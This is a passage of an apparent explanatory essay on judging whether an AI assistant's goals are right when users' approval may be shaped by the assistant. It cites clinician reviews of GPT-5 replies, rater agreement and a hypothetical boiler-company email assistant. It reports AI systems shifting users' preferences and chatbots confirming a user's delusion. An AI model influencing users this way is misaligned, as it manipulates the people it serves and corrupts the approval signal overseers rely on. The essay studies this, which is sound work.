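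Asking users for a second judgement later can reveal regret, which some of Claude's users felt after sending messages it had written. But if they keep using the system in the meantime, it has more time to influence them. A break from the system avoids this but can be expensive. Zhao and colleagues had to pay their participants to give up AI for two weeks. A break can also miss changes that persist through it, as may have happened when Gauthier and colleagues switched off X's algorithm.

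A user with a delusion may be grateful to a chatbot that confirms it, so his approval is a poor guide, but a clinician can recognise that the reply is harmful. For its work on sensitive conversations, OpenAI had more than 170 outside psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors write ideal answers, rate models' replies or advise on the approach. Clinicians found that the updated GPT-5 gave 39–52% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o in difficult test conversations.

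The clinicians agreed with one another on 71–77% of the replies. Two people guessing at random between "desirable" and "undesirable" would agree about half the time, so the clinicians shared a standard, but a loose one. OpenAI also chose the reviewers, and some of them may use ChatGPT. As more people use AI, it will become harder to find experts who don't. Even those who avoid it may be influenced by it through other people, just as podcast listeners can hear words ChatGPT uses often without using it themselves.

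Approval from people whom the system hasn't influenced is stronger evidence that its goals are right than approval from its users. In the example with even odds, it would raise the probability that the assistant's goals are right to 75%, compared with 53% for approval from users. But reviewers who don't know the work may approve of a bad draft or reject a good one, which makes their verdicts less informative. A developer would do better to use several safeguards, because each misses different problems.

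Suppose the boiler company's January records show a preference for blunt emails, and offices without the assistant prefer them too, but the manager still prefers warm ones after a month's break. The assistant has probably given her a lasting taste for warmth. The company can ask whether she knew this was happening and could have stopped it, but even if both answers are yes, it still won't know which emails to send. The emails are for customers, but its regular customers have been reading warm ones all year. Instead of asking them, the company would learn more by randomly assigning new customers to receive warm or blunt emails and finding out which group was better served.
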